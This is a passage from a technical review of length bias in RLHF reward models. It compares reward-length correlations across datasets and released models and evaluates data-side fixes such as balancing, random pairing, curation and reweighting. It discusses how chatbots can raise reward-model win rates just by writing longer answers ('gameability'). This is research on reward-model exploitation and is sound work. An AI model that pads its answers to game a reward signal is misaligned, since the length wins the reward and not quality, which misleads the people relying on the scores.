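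Chen and colleagues mainly aimed to separate length from quality inside the reward model. They gave the network two outputs and trained their sum on the preference pairs, with an added penalty that pushed one output to correlate with the number of tokens and the other not to. After training, they removed the length output. The remaining output had a Pearson correlation with length of −0.05, and its accuracy was still 70.1%. When they also forced the two outputs to use different directions in the network's internal state, the correlation was −0.03 and accuracy was 69.2%.

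This looks as if the problem were solved, but the accuracies for the two kinds of pair tell a different story:

| Reward model | Pooled Pearson | Accuracy when the chosen response is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.45 | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| Length output removed (second version) | −0.03 | 82.4% | 45.4% |

On HH, the ordinary reward model gave the longer response the higher score in about 78% of pairs. Removing the length output lowered this to about 73%, compared with 66% for the human labels. The removal eliminated the pooled correlation between score and length but only slightly changed how the model ranked responses to the same prompt.

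The form of the penalty probably explains this. Chen and colleagues computed the correlation over batches of responses to many different prompts, separately for chosen and rejected responses. The network can satisfy the penalty by lowering its scores for prompts that tend to get long responses, while still giving higher scores to the longer of two responses to the same prompt. The negative correlation between prompts then cancels the positive correlation within them. The correction would therefore shorten the results of best-of-N selection much less than the drop from 0.45 to −0.03 suggests.

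Zhao and colleagues applied the same method to their HH pairs, and their accuracies showed the same pattern for one of the two models. The share of pairs in which the longer response scored higher fell from about 65% to 63% for Qwen and from about 69% to 63% for Gemma.

### UltraFeedback and SHP

Published correlations between score and length are hard to find for reward models trained only on UltraFeedback or only on SHP. The available figures come from models trained on these datasets combined with other data.

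The closest available figure for UltraFeedback is for UltraRM, a reward model with 13 billion parameters that the dataset's creators released. In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) sampled eight responses to each of about 2,000 prompts and found an average within-prompt Pearson correlation of 0.19 between UltraRM's scores and response length. This is far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found with the same statistic and number of responses per prompt. But UltraRM appears to have been trained on Anthropic HH, SHP and a set of human comparisons between summaries as well as UltraFeedback, so it is unclear whether UltraFeedback alone would give a higher or lower correlation.

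ArmoRM, another reward model, provides only indirect evidence of a correlation with length. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes how the model predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combines them into one score. To stop verbosity from influencing the other ratings, its developers subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of them, chosen so that the adjusted rating has zero Spearman correlation with verbosity on responses from UltraFeedback.

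The ratings were presumably correlated with verbosity on those responses, since the correction would otherwise have been pointless. Even so, the size of that correlation before the correction would not show how strongly scores correlate with length in a reward model trained on a single dataset, because ArmoRM learned its ratings from eight datasets and a predicted verbosity rating is not a token count.

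Stanford's page for the SHP dataset gives model accuracies but no length imbalance or reward–length coefficient. It reports that a FLAN-T5 model trained on all 18 forums predicts the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time, with accuracies on individual forums ranging from 65% to 80%. SHP's creators also released two SteamSHP preference models, with 780 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained both on SHP and the helpfulness part of HH, so a coefficient for SteamSHP would not isolate the effect of SHP.

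Posts and comments in SHP can run to about 10,000 tokens, but Stanford recommends keeping the whole input under 512 tokens by shortening the post and skipping pairs that still do not fit. A reward model that follows this advice is never trained on the longest comments, so a correlation measured on them would describe its behaviour outside the range of its training data.

The labelling rule might also create a link between preference and length. The preferred comment is always the later one, and later comments may tend to be longer because long comments take more time to write. The comments and labels are public, so it would be easy to check whether this effect exists and is large enough to matter.

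### The values side by side

The table collects results for ordinary reward models, before any correction for length. "Longer scores higher" is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the longer response higher, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training data | Reward model | Statistic | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | LLaMA-7B | Within-prompt Pearson | 0.72 |
| Stack Exchange | LLaMA-7B | Within-prompt Pearson | 0.55 |
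| RLCD | LLaMA-7B | Within-prompt Pearson | 0.67 |
| Anthropic HH, harmlessness only | Singhal and colleagues' model | Within-prompt Pearson | about −0.3 |
| Anthropic HH | BLOOMZ setup | Pearson, apparently pooled | 0.39 |
| Anthropic HH | LLaMA setup | Pearson, apparently pooled | 0.28 |
| Anthropic HH | Alpaca setup | Pearson, apparently pooled | 0.18 |
| Anthropic HH | Qwen2.5-7B | Longer scores higher | 65% |
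| Anthropic HH | Gemma2-9B | Longer scores higher | 69% |
| OpenAssistant | Vicuna-7B | Pooled Pearson | 0.45 |
| OpenAssistant | Vicuna-7B | Longer scores higher | 78% |
| UltraFeedback, SHP, HH and summaries | UltraRM-13B | Within-prompt Pearson | 0.19 |
| UltraFeedback only | – | – | none found |
| SHP only | – | – | none found |

The WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD rows are the most comparable because one group produced them with the same base model and procedure, although the token limit probably affected Stack Exchange more. The harmlessness and UltraRM rows use the same statistic on other prompts and responses, so their signs and any large differences can be compared, but a gap of 0.05 would not be meaningful.

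The pooled coefficients for HH and OpenAssistant are not comparable with the within-prompt ones. The percentages are a better basis for comparison because they also compare responses to a single prompt. The bell-curve conversion puts the within-prompt coefficients for WebGPT, RLCD and Stack Exchange at about 76%, 73% and 69%. On that scale, the two HH models from 2026 are close to Stack Exchange, and OpenAssistant is slightly above WebGPT. UltraRM, the only model in the table trained on a mixture of datasets, is at about 56%.

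## How the training data mix changes the correlation

UltraRM's low correlation can't be attributed to its data mix, because it also differs from the other reward models in size, base model and test prompts. Firmer evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed only the training pairs and measured the correlation again.

### How a slight imbalance grows during training

At the start of training, every pair has a score gap of about zero, and the penalty falls by about 0.5 for each point added to the gap. Every pair therefore influences the network equally, and what the network learns first depends on how many pairs change its weights in the same direction.

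A simplified reward model might add up a few features, one of which is being the longer of the two responses. In WebGPT, the longer response is chosen in 55.7 of every 100 pairs. Those pairs push the weight on length up and the other 44.3 push it down, for a net push of 0.5 × 11.4, or 5.7. A content feature that appears in only 4 of every 100 pairs but always identifies the better response gets a net push of 0.5 × 4, or 2. The model therefore learns length nearly three times as fast as the content feature, even though length is much less reliable, because almost every pair has a longer response.

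Once the reward model's scores fit the labels, training puts less pressure on the model to rely on length. By then, however, the model already ranks responses by length wherever it has learned nothing else to distinguish them.

Singhal and colleagues' training records from five passes through the data are consistent with this. Most score gaps stayed near zero, and the confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favoured the longer response. The wrong predictions are the stronger evidence, because models that were merely bad at judging content would have made confident mistakes in favour of shorter and longer responses alike.

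The researchers suspect that the models came to rely on length because a small set of easy pairs, in which the better response is also the longer one, has an outsized influence on training. When they removed the pairs with gaps near zero and trained on the rest, the gaps spread out much as before. They take this as a sign that the remaining pairs are enough to teach the models to favor length. When they instead removed the easiest pairs from RLCD, the gaps shrank to resemble WebGPT's. The easy RLCD pairs had probably taught the model something about content too.

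### Three changes to the training pairs

Singhal and colleagues then tried three ways of changing the data.

Length balancing directly removes the imbalance between pairs where the chosen response is longer and pairs where it is shorter. The researchers grouped pairs by the difference in length between their two responses, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped the surplus pairs at random. In the balanced data, the longer response is the chosen one in about half the pairs.

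Random pairing adds 25% more pairs to the training data. Each new pair labels a prompt's rejected response as chosen and a response chosen for a different prompt as rejected. This trains the reward model to score a poor answer to the question above a good answer to a different one.

Truncation keeps about half of the pairs, selected by an earlier reward model's confidence in them. The paper describes the selected pairs as low-confidence, but its inequalities would select the high-confidence ones, so it is unclear which half the researchers kept.

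The table gives the within-prompt correlation for each version, with accuracy in brackets.

| Training data | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.72 (61.5%) | 0.55 (70%) | 0.67 (80%) |
| Length balancing | −0.13 (52.6%) | −0.09 (61.9%) | 0.62 (73.1%) |
| Random pairing | 0.35 (62.5%) | 0.37 (72.6%) | 0.43 (80%) |
| Truncation | 0.67 (58.8%) | 0.31 (59.5%) | 0.57 (77.2%) |

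On WebGPT, balancing eliminated the positive correlation and lowered accuracy to 52.6%. With about 1,600 test pairs, that is barely distinguishable from guessing, and it is below the 55.7% from always picking the longer response. One would expect this result if the original model had learned little besides length.

The Stack Exchange results are more encouraging. The balanced model had a correlation near zero and still beat the length rule, 61.9% to 59.6%, so it must have learned to use something other than length. Its accuracy fell by 8 points, but part of that fall may be because the test pairs presumably still favoured longer responses, so a model loses accuracy on them by not using length. Balancing also discards data, because each pair with a longer chosen response needs one with a shorter chosen response to match it. It can keep at most 89% of the WebGPT pairs, 81% of the Stack Exchange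 pairs and 74% of the RLCD pairs.

Random pairing was the only change that lowered the correlation on all three datasets without lowering accuracy. It halved the correlation on WebGPT and cut it by about a third on the other two. This is surprising because the method does not explicitly account for length. The researchers tried it mainly because it had made reward models more robust in early tests.

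Adding these pairs may reduce the correlation for two reasons. First, they teach the model to check whether a response fits its prompt, so scores also vary with fit and length accounts for a smaller share of the variation. In the training records for WebGPT, the added pairs had large positive score gaps, and the original pairs also shifted somewhat toward confident correct predictions. Second, the added pairs rank rejected responses, which tend to be shorter, above chosen ones, but this has only a small effect on the overall length imbalance. Even if the added WebGPT pairs favored shorter responses as strongly as the original pairs favor longer ones, the share of pairs with a longer chosen response would only fall from 55.7% to 53.4%.

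Truncation was less effective, lowering accuracy on every dataset and barely changing the correlation on WebGPT. On Stack Exchange, it reduced the correlation to 0.31 but also reduced accuracy to 59.5%, no better than always picking the longer response.

### Why balancing failed on RLCD

Balancing lowered the RLCD correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. Singhal and colleagues say the bias may be harder to eliminate in RLCD, but they did not test an explanation.

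The most likely explanation is that, as noted earlier, an instruction to be unhelpful may make a response both worse and shorter. Balancing the data removes the correlation between length and the label but not the one between length and content, so the network can still learn to score concrete advice above evasion. If concrete responses in a new sample average 80 tokens and evasive ones average 40, the scores will correlate with length even though the network gives length no weight.

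The balanced model's accuracy of 73.1% supports this explanation. It was far higher than on the other two datasets, so the model had plenty to learn from the RLCD pairs besides length. If the explanation is right, much of the remaining 0.62 correlation is not length bias.

Balancing the whole dataset also does not balance each kind of prompt. The longer response might usually win when someone asks for information and usually lose when someone makes small talk. A reward model that reads the prompt can learn both patterns, and the average correlation then depends on which prompts the researchers test. The 10-token steps may also matter a little, because some imbalance could remain within each step. Ten tokens is more than a fifth of the average RLCD response but only 6% of the average WebGPT answer.

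The way to tell these explanations apart is to change the length of a response, keep its content and see whether the score moves.

### Pairs that vary length and content separately

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, built training data on this principle. They started from a public collection of about 699,000 preference pairs, kept those whose preferred response was clearly longer, and sampled 50,000. They then used GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to rewrite the responses. One set of rewrites changed the length but kept the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler and repeated sentences. The other set kept the length but changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information. The rewrites produced about 945,000 new pairs in total.

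The researchers used the first set to find pairs that a reward model had ranked by length. In each pair, the longer response had scored higher. They rewrote it multiple times to about the length of the shorter one and scored the rewrites. If a majority scored below the shorter response, they concluded that the longer one had won because of its length. By this test, 47% of the pairs were length-biased. This is not an estimate for preference data in general, because the sample included only pairs in which the longer response was preferred.

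For each such pair of responses, A and B, the new training data matches the shortened version of A with B and labels B as chosen. It also matches original responses with versions that have the same length but worse content. The final set has about 412,000 pairs.

The weak point is the assumption that shortening A preserves everything that made it better. If the short version drops a useful caveat, the reversal reflects lost content. Kim and colleagues used a classifier to filter out rewrites that changed the meaning, but it could easily miss a small loss. Wherever it did, the new label trains the reward model to score a fuller answer too low.

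The evaluation covers several reward models with 3 billion parameters. Its main measure, called length-controlled accuracy, uses pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In each pair, people preferred the considerably shorter response. The last row gives the accuracy of random guessing.

| Reward model | Length-controlled accuracy | RewardBench | RewardBench 2, without ties |
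|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.9% | 48.6% | 25.0% |
| Original, fully retrained on the new pairs | 49.3% | 50.6% | 27.6% |
| Original, with only a small add-on trained | 24.8% | 49.7% | 28.8% |
| Base language model trained on the new pairs | 50.8% | 48.6% | 27.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The original model got three out of four of the length-controlled pairs wrong, which shows a strong preference for longer responses. Full retraining doubled its accuracy, but only to the level of chance. Every model also scored close to chance on both versions of RewardBench. The new pairs evidently removed the preference for length, but these benchmarks give little sign that the models learned to judge content instead. However, chatbots trained with the new reward models won more length-controlled comparisons than a chatbot trained with the original, which suggests that the scores carried some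 information about quality.

Kim and colleagues also plotted scores against length on the RewardBench responses. The original model's scores rose steeply with length, but those of the fully retrained models did not. The paper gives no coefficient for these plots, so the size of the change cannot be compared with the balancing results.

### Large curated collections

Recent developers have mostly changed the data on a much larger scale, by checking the labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs and trained a family of reward models on the 26 million they kept after curation.

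The pipeline had two stages. In the first, human annotators verified a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines to check facts and running code to test it. Language models labelled more pairs, using the human judgements as examples. A reward model trained on the result was tested against the verified pairs. The pipeline then fetched similar pairs for labelling, up to eight for each pair the model got wrong but only one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. After eight rounds, this stage had produced about 1 million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models screened the remaining millions of pairs automatically.

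The paper's main text describes no filter for length. It deals with length through RM-Bench, a benchmark with three versions of each right and wrong answer: a short one, a long one in plain text, and a long one with headings and lists. In "Easy" comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, in "Normal" ones the styles match, and in "Hard" ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. A reward model that relies on length or formatting will do well on Easy and badly on Hard. The table compares two generations of Skywork reward model, both built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

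| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version (v0.2) | 70.5% | 74.2% | 49.3% |
| V2, trained on 26 million curated pairs | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| V2, with discarded pairs added and their labels swapped | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% |

The gap between Easy and Hard halved from 21 points to 10.5, then shrank to 4 points when the researchers added discarded pairs with the labels reversed. The amount of data alone probably doesn't explain the change, because adding 12 million uncurated pairs in an earlier experiment barely improved benchmark accuracy.

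Curation could make a reward model rely less on length even when that isn't the goal. An annotator who has run the code has less reason to be swayed by a long explanation of it. If the model's confident mistakes tend to be on pairs where the better response is shorter, as in the older datasets, adding similar pairs may supply the examples it lacks. These are guesses, because RM-Bench varies formatting along with length, and a model that judges content better will show a smaller gap anyway.

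Fein and colleagues describe the Skywork V2 models and the Allen Institute's RewardBench 2 models as trained on data curated to eliminate a preference for verbosity. They argue that such curation can overcorrect, because several of these models picked the right answer to a mathematics problem less often when it was wordy. Neither developer's paper describes a step aimed at verbosity in its main text. The models' lower accuracy on wordy answers may be due to overcorrection, but it could just as well be a side effect of some other choice in the data.

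### Weighting pairs by length

A developer can also keep the same pairs but give some more weight than others. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) did this in *Patterning in Practice*, training a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the smaller dataset behind the earlier Skywork models.

A method called patterning estimates how giving each training pair more weight would change the reward model's errors on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of RM-Bench. It then calculates weights that should raise errors on Easy and lower them on Hard. The researchers retrain the model with those weights, swapping the labels of any pair whose weight is negative.

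The weights turned out to be lower for pairs with a much longer chosen response, with a correlation of −0.23 between the weight and the difference in word count. To check whether length was all that mattered, the researchers also built weights from length alone:

weight = 0.97 − 2.47z

Here z is how far the pair's length difference (chosen minus rejected) lies above the average, in standard deviations. The formula sets the weight for pairs with z between −1 and 1, and all other pairs have a weight of 1. The table gives the results of a single run.

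| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

The length-only weights lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 for patterning. The length-only weights also reversed the bias, so the model did much better when the wrong answer was the longer or more formatted one.

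The effect was so drastic because the formula's weight turns negative once z exceeds about 0.39 and reaches −1.5 at z = 1. If the researchers treated negative weights as they did in patterning, the model learned the opposite of the original label for many pairs with a longer chosen response. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the strength and that a gentler version might work better. The 9.4-point loss therefore comes from one very strong correction, and a mild one could lead to a much smaller loss.

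A second set of patterning weights, calculated separately for each subject area of RM-Bench, had almost no correlation with length. It still raised accuracy on Hard by 10.2 points on average over five runs, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. Making a reward model less dependent on style does not seem to require giving less weight to every pair with a long chosen response.

Some of those pairs are labeled correctly. The dataset contains 2,112 pairs in which the rejected response is a short refusal and the chosen one is at least twice as long. Nearly all come from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and many involve requests that sound alarming but are harmless, so the long response is better. The first set of patterning weights cut the influence of these pairs by roughly three-quarters. On RM-Bench prompts of the same kind, accuracy on the Easy comparisons fell from 96.3% to 52.2%.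 Resetting only these pairs' weights to 1 raised it to 83.0% without reducing the gain on the Hard comparisons.

### Combining datasets

The WildGuard pairs illustrate why a mixture's overall length balance may not predict how strongly a reward model's scores correlate with length. If the prompts in two datasets differ recognisably, as requests for advice differ from requests for help with a crime, the model can learn a different length preference for each kind. Suppose the longer response wins 60% of the time in one dataset and 40% of the time in the other. Combining equal numbers of pairs from each gives a balanced mixture, but the model can still learn to prefer longer responses to one kind of prompt and shorter responses to the other.

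Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on a preference mixture made for the Tulu chat models, on the Skywork mixture, and on both together. The Skywork data helped more with safety and staying on topic, the Tulu data helped more with factuality, and the combination gave the highest average accuracy for every base model. These comparisons only cover accuracy, so the effect of the mixtures on the reward–length correlation has to be inferred from released models, which also differ in many ways other than their data.

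The patterning experiment provides a more direct clue, because averaging its estimates over a source predicts what would happen if that source made up slightly more of the training data. Wang and colleagues report these averages for two sources. OffsetBias, about 11% of the pairs, was built to counter stylistic preferences and includes short answers chosen over long ones that miss the point. Magpie Ultra, about 30%, sets answers from a chat model against often garbled text from a base model. For chat prompts, the predicted changes in error are as follows, in units that matter only relative to each other:

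| Source given more weight | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Average pair in the dataset | 0.000 | −0.027 |
| OffsetBias | +0.026 | −0.074 |
| Magpie Ultra | −0.012 | −0.005 |

A larger share of OffsetBias data should make the reward model less accurate when the elaborate answer is right and more accurate when it is wrong, as would happen if the model relied less on length and formatting. A larger share of Magpie Ultra data should improve accuracy mainly when the elaborate answer is right. These predictions are about RM-Bench errors after small changes to one reward model's data mix, so they indicate which way each source would move the correlation but not how far.

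## Values found across released open reward models

Developers who download a reward model often know little about its training data, so they need measurements of the finished model. The most useful surveys score the same responses with many models, which means any difference between the correlation coefficients comes from the models rather than from the texts or their lengths.

### Thirty-three models on RewardBench

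The broadest survey, by Huang and colleagues in 2024, covered 33 reward models from that August's RewardBench leaderboard, leaving out any that did no better than random guessing. For each model, they computed a pooled Spearman coefficient between score and character count over the benchmark's 5,970 responses.

The absolute values of the coefficients averaged 0.293, with a spread of 0.184. The paper calls this spread a variance, but it is almost certainly a standard deviation. Numbers between 0 and 1 that average 0.293 cannot have a variance above 0.207, so a variance of 0.184 would require nearly all of them to be near 0 or 1. A standard deviation of 0.184 still means that the models differed a lot. Some had almost no correlation with length, and a few had coefficients that probably exceeded 0.5. The squared coefficients average 0.293² + 0.184², or about 0.12, so length accounted for roughly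 12% of the variation in score ranks on average.

Some of the coefficients were negative. The paper plots the individual values but does not list them, so the signed average is unknown. If five of the 33 were negative and all were of similar size, the signed average would be about 0.20.

The better responses in RewardBench tend to be shorter, so correct rankings within pairs can't explain the positive coefficients. Huang and colleagues report that always picking the shorter response of a pair is right 60% of the time, and 90% in Chat Hard, the benchmark's most difficult part. By the bell-curve conversion, a reward model that ranked every pair correctly would have a correlation of about −0.3 between score and length among responses to the same prompt. The positive coefficients must come from mistakes in favour of longer responses, differences between prompts, or both.

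If mistakes were the main source, models with a stronger preference for length should do worse on Chat Hard. They did, but the correlation between length preference and Chat Hard accuracy was only −0.28. With 33 models, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.18 in either direction.

### Asking the same chatbot for more or less detail

Huang and colleagues also ran a check that deliberately changes response length. They used each of the ten highest-ranked reward models on the leaderboard to judge chatbots on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval. For each instruction, the reward model scored the chatbot's answer and a GPT-4 model's answer, and the formula for paired comparisons converted the score gap into the chatbot's probability of winning. The chatbot's win rate was the average of these probabilities.

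Five chatbots answered the instructions three times: normally, with a request for as much detail as possible, and with a request to be concise but include all the necessary information. The researchers calculated how much each chatbot's win rate varied across the three versions and averaged this variation over the five chatbots. They call the average gameability, because a high value means that a chatbot can improve its win rate just by changing how much it writes.

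Eight of the ten reward models, including FsfairX, RM-Mistral-7B and Eurus-RM-7b, had both high gameability and low accuracy on 17 test pairs designed to expose a preference for length. The exceptions were Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM and internlm2-20b-reward. The models' rankings on the two measures were nearly opposite, with a Spearman coefficient of −0.879.

Each measure is weak alone. With only 17 pairs, one extra mistake lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Gameability is measured without labels for the better answer, so a reward model could have a high value because the detailed answers were more useful. Agreement between the two measures is more convincing, since the 17 pairs do have a known better answer. The accuracy of Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM needs some caution, because the test pairs come from the same paper as the OffsetBias training data. Its low gameability is better evidence,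 because the gameability test was independent of that paper.

This check avoids the main weakness of the pooled coefficients. It compares three versions of an answer from the same chatbot for each prompt, so differences between prompts can't produce the result. It suggests that most of the leading open reward models of mid-2024 gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question. It doesn't show how strong the correlation would be among ordinary samples, which vary much less in length than answers written under opposite instructions.

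### Three models on RewardBench 2

Fein and colleagues scored the responses in RewardBench 2 with newer models and computed the same kind of coefficient, a pooled Spearman correlation between score and length in characters. The table gives the results for an OpenAssistant model from 2023 and two models from 2025, along with each model's accuracy on the benchmark. Guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%.

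| Reward model | Spearman | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 0.611 | 0.597 to 0.624 | 26.4% |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.369 | 0.350 to 0.389 | 79.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, 8 billion | 0.267 | 0.247 to 0.289 | 89.4% |

Length accounts for about 37% of the variation in score ranks for DeBERTa, 14% for the AllenAI model and 7% for the Skywork model. The intervals are about as narrow as they would be for 7,000 to 8,000 independent responses. Most of the responses come in groups of four to the same prompt, so the uncertainty for a new set of prompts is probably larger, but it is unlikely to be large enough to explain the gaps of 0.10 and 0.24 between the models' correlations.

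DeBERTa's results also suggest that length is nearly useless for finding the right answer in RewardBench 2. Its scores follow length more closely than those of any other model in the study, yet its accuracy is barely above guessing. Its average score was 0.514 for chosen responses and 0.509 for rejected ones. If the chosen response were usually the longest of the four, a model that favours length should have done noticeably better. A direct comparison of the lengths would be stronger evidence.

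Given this, the positive coefficients of the two accurate models are more likely to come from differences between prompts than from good judgement within prompts. The AllenAI model had a slightly negative within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval, and both models were less likely to pick a correct mathematics answer when it was wordy.

The coefficient falls as accuracy rises, and still does when the study's two Qwen-based Skywork models are included. Ranking the five models by accuracy gives exactly the reverse of ranking them by correlation, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The more accurate models may still add as many points for length, because the coefficient also shrinks when other qualities move the score more, as with the single-dataset models.

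### Five candidates for each of 5,000 prompts

*PIKA* measured the correlation on the kind of responses a developer would score when building a training set. GPT-4o wrote demanding prompts in the role of various experts, then wrote several answers to each. A reward model scored the answers, and the pipeline kept either the best one or the best and worst as a preference pair. The reward model is not named in the length analysis, but the paper's default is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had a coefficient of 0.267 on RewardBench 2.

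The pooled correlation was 0.31, the longest candidate won for 30.8% of prompts, and chosen responses were 7.5% longer than rejected ones (5,343 characters against 4,969). *PIKA* concludes from these results that length is not the dominant factor.

The first result supports the conclusion, though its value of 0.31 is pooled. If that value is a Pearson coefficient, as the symbol r suggests, a linear relationship with length accounts for about 10% of the variation in scores.

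The second result makes it possible to estimate the within-prompt value. If lengths and scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, the chance that the longest of five candidates also has the highest score is approximately

chance = 0.20 + 0.34r + 0.13r²

where r is the within-prompt correlation and is not too large. A chance of 30.8% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. The relation within prompts was therefore nearly as strong as the pooled one, unlike in the AlpacaEval measurements, where most of the pooled correlation came from differences between prompts.

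The third result, the small difference in length, mostly reflects how similar in length the candidates were, so it is weak evidence that length hardly matters. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.28, the highest-scoring of five responses should be about 0.65 standard deviations longer than the lowest-scoring one. A gap of 374 characters then implies a standard deviation of roughly 570 characters, or 11% of the average length. Even a reward model that ranked the candidates by length alone would have produced a gap of about 1,300 characters, or 30%.

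The conclusion in *PIKA* is still right as worded, because most of the variation in scores comes from something other than length. But a correlation of 0.28 is about twice the 0.134 that Fein and colleagues found for the Skywork model on AlpacaEval. The prompts may explain the difference. One asks for the common causes of eye twitching, how to treat and prevent it, and when surgery becomes an option. An answer that skips one of those parts will be both shorter and worse. Separating the effect of such omissions from the effect of length itself would require quality ratings for the individual candidates.

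The effect on the dataset is small in either case. The winning response was probably about 190 characters longer than the average candidate, or less than 4%. The same correlation would have a larger effect if the candidates varied more in length.

### Whether the correlation has fallen since 2023

In order of release, the pooled values seem to fall and then level off: 0.611 for a model from 2023, an average of 0.293 for the models on the 2024 leaderboard, and 0.267 to 0.369 for the two models from 2025. All of these are Spearman coefficients with length measured in characters, but they are hard to compare because the models scored different responses.

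In RewardBench the better response is usually the shorter one, whereas in RewardBench 2 length seems to reveal little about quality. This affects even a reward model with no length bias. Suppose its scores have a correlation of a with true quality, its errors are unrelated to length, and quality has a correlation of q with length in the chosen set of responses. Then

reward–length correlation = a × q

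If q is −0.3, an unbiased model with a equal to 0.3 has a reward–length correlation of −0.09. If later training raises a to 0.8, the correlation falls by 0.15 to −0.24, even though the model still has no length bias. On responses where q is 0.3, the same improvement would raise the correlation by 0.15. The 2024 average also ignores signs, so it is higher than the signed average. These two features of the 2024 survey have opposite effects, and it's unclear which is larger.

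RewardBench 2 allows a comparison on identical responses, and the correlation with length falls sharply from 2023 to 2025. But DeBERTa is the only 2023 model in that comparison, and it scored close to chance on the benchmark, so the difference may be due more to its weakness than its age.

Within-prompt values for chat prompts are different. The table's values for FsfairX, GRM and INF are rough conversions of the percentages that Shinoda and colleagues found for sampled responses, based on the bell-curve assumption. The other values are the estimate for *PIKA* and coefficients from earlier sections.

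| Reward model | Year of release | Within-prompt correlation |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM | 2023 | 0.19 |
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 2023 | 0.17 |
| FsfairX | 2024 | about 0.20 |
| GRM, 2 billion parameters | 2024 | about 0.07 |
| INF | 2024 | about 0.01 |
| AllenAI, Llama | 2025 | −0.06 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, on AlpacaEval | 2025 | 0.13 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama, on *PIKA* prompts | 2025 | about 0.28 |

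The correlation does not decline steadily from older to newer models. The last two rows are almost certainly for the same model, yet the gap between them is larger than the gap between UltraRM's result and the Skywork model's AlpacaEval result. On AlpacaEval, where the Skywork model and DeBERTa scored the same responses to the same prompts, the Skywork model's correlation is only slightly lower. The clearest drop is on the grade-school mathematics questions, from 0.30 for DeBERTa to between −0.02 and 0.03 for the four newer models. Newer reward models may have improved most where they can check whether an answer is correct.

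The table leaves out the much higher correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 from 2023 because Singhal and colleagues trained each of those models on a single dataset. Today's released models are trained on broader data, which accounts for at least part of the difference, so the gap doesn't measure two years of progress.

Tests in which style conflicts with quality also give mixed results. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five open reward models on the Hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted. It also tested them on a new set of pairs, built from human votes on chatbot answers, in which style and human preference conflict. The newest model, a small Skywork-Reward-V2 model from 2025, was the most accurate on the RM-Bench comparisons, at 60.0%. On the pairs from human votes it was right only 22.9% of the time, compared with 50.7% for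 InternLM2-7B, from 2024. The other three models, also from 2024, scored between 20.3% and 36.2% on these pairs.

An accuracy of 22.9% is far below chance, so style, or something closely related to it, clearly influenced this model's scores. But because every pair in the set is a conflict, a reward model with a mild preference for elaborate answers could fail most of them and still have only a modest correlation with length on ordinary responses. Style also covers more than length, so these accuracies can't substitute for a correlation coefficient.

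Published coefficients are hard to find for reward models released in 2026. Three papers from that year (Fein and colleagues, Shinoda and colleagues, and *BiasReducer*) tested models from 2023 to 2025. A fair comparison over time would score several samples per prompt with many models from each year and report signed within-prompt coefficients. It would need no new training, since the older models can still be downloaded.

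## Whether larger reward models depend less on length

A fair test of the effect of size varies only the number of parameters. It uses the same preference pairs, training recipe and base model family for every reward model, and scores the same responses with each one. Most of the released models compared so far don't meet these conditions, because they differ in data and base model as well as size.

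A larger reward model may learn subtler features of content from the same preference pairs, in which case length would explain less of the variation in its scores. But if the labels favour longer responses, a model that fits them better will still learn some of that preference.

### One reward model in two sizes

The only pair of reward models that meets these conditions and has published coefficients seems to be the Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen3 language models with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters. Both were trained on the same 26 million curated preference pairs, and Fein and colleagues scored the same responses with each.

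| Measure | 0.6 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Spearman, RewardBench 2 | 0.465 | 0.296 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.447 to 0.482 | 0.275 to 0.316 |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | 69.8% | 85.4% |
| Within-prompt Pearson, AlpacaEval | 0.088 | 0.065 |
| Within-prompt Pearson, GSM8K | −0.024 | −0.005 |

On RewardBench 2, length accounts for about 22% of the variation in score ranks for the smaller model and 9% for the larger one. The confidence intervals are far apart, so the choice of responses is very unlikely to explain the difference.

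Among responses to the same prompt, the difference between the two models nearly disappears. If the responses to an AlpacaEval prompt have a standard deviation of 100 tokens, the highest-scoring of 64 would be about 20 tokens longer than average under the smaller model and 15 under the larger one, a difference a developer would hardly notice. On the mathematics questions, both values are close to zero.

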